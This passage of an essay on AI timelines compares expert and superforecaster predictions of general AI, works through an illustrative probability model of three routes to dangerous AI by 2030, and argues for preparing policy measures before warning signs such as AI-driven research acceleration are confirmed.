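Forecasts often seem to contradict one another because they address different questions. In the March 2025 survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question gave no date and didn't cover what the scaled-up models might help people discover, so someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030.

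*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts collected in April and May, before the autumn's famous proofs. The forecasters estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. This is a very high bar, since a single occupation in which AI fell short would delay the date, and AI could become dangerous well before meeting it.

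In November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as inefficient learning would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is compatible with a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 because a median leaves room for much earlier dates.

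### An illustration with three routes

A simple calculation shows how beliefs about GPT-style models affect such estimates. The numbers here are only an illustration and come from no survey. Suppose the chance of dangerous general AI by the end of 2030 is 80% if the direct route is the right one, 50% for the research route and 5% for the slow route. The overall chance is then

P = 0.80 × w(direct) + 0.50 × w(research) + 0.05 × w(slow)

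where each w is how likely a person thinks that route is, and the three add up to 1.

| Person | Direct | Research | Slow | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly confident in present methods | 40% | 30% | 30% | 49% |
| Doubts them, trusts automated research | 10% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Doubts them, trusts it less | 10% | 30% | 60% | 26% |
| Doubts both | 10% | 20% | 70% | 22% |

The second and third people have the same low opinion of GPT-style models as general intelligences, but their estimates are 40% and 26% respectively. Doubt about present methods lowers a person's estimate by only 9 points if they expect those methods to lead to their own replacement.

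The second person's estimate also depends on the assumed 50% chance that automated research succeeds by 2030. If that chance were only 20%, the estimate would fall from 40% to 22%, and at 80% it would rise to 58%. The most important belief is therefore how far AI can improve AI without long experience of the outside world, because it affects both the weights and the research route's chance of success. Whether language models can themselves become generally intelligent matters less, though most of the public argument is about that.

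The calculation leaves out Byrnes's scenario, in which people make a breakthrough with little help from AI. Moving 10% of the weight from the slow route to this scenario, and giving it a 15% chance by 2030, would raise the total by only one percentage point. The effect on warning time would be much larger, because the slow route would give years of notice and Byrnes's scenario might give none.

### Preparing before the question is settled

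People already disagree about whether one agreed warning sign, "dramatic acceleration", has appeared. Anthropic's policy defines it as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its November filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Experts may recognise such a sign only months after it appears, so anyone who waits for it before preparing could start too late.

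Suppose it takes three years to pass laws, train inspectors and secure data centres against theft. If clear evidence comes one year before the danger and people start only then, they will be two years late. Someone who doubts both present methods and automated research would still put the chance of danger by 2030 at about one in five. If starting early means a loss of 1 unit and being late means a loss of 20, this person's expected loss from waiting is 4.4 units, so starting now is the better choice even for them. The balance would change if preparation were very expensive or if waiting would make it much more effective.

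Some preparation would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI doesn't speed up its own development and computing power stops growing.

However, the routes call for different measures. Limits on large training runs suit the direct route, while the research route calls for inspections of what companies do with unreleased models. If Reed is right, governments should pay more attention to who holds the data on real work, because AI companies will need it. None of these measures would do much about a small group with a few graphics cards. For that case, Byrnes recommends working out how to give a brain-like learner safe motives before anyone knows how to build one, which is why he studies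 the human brain.
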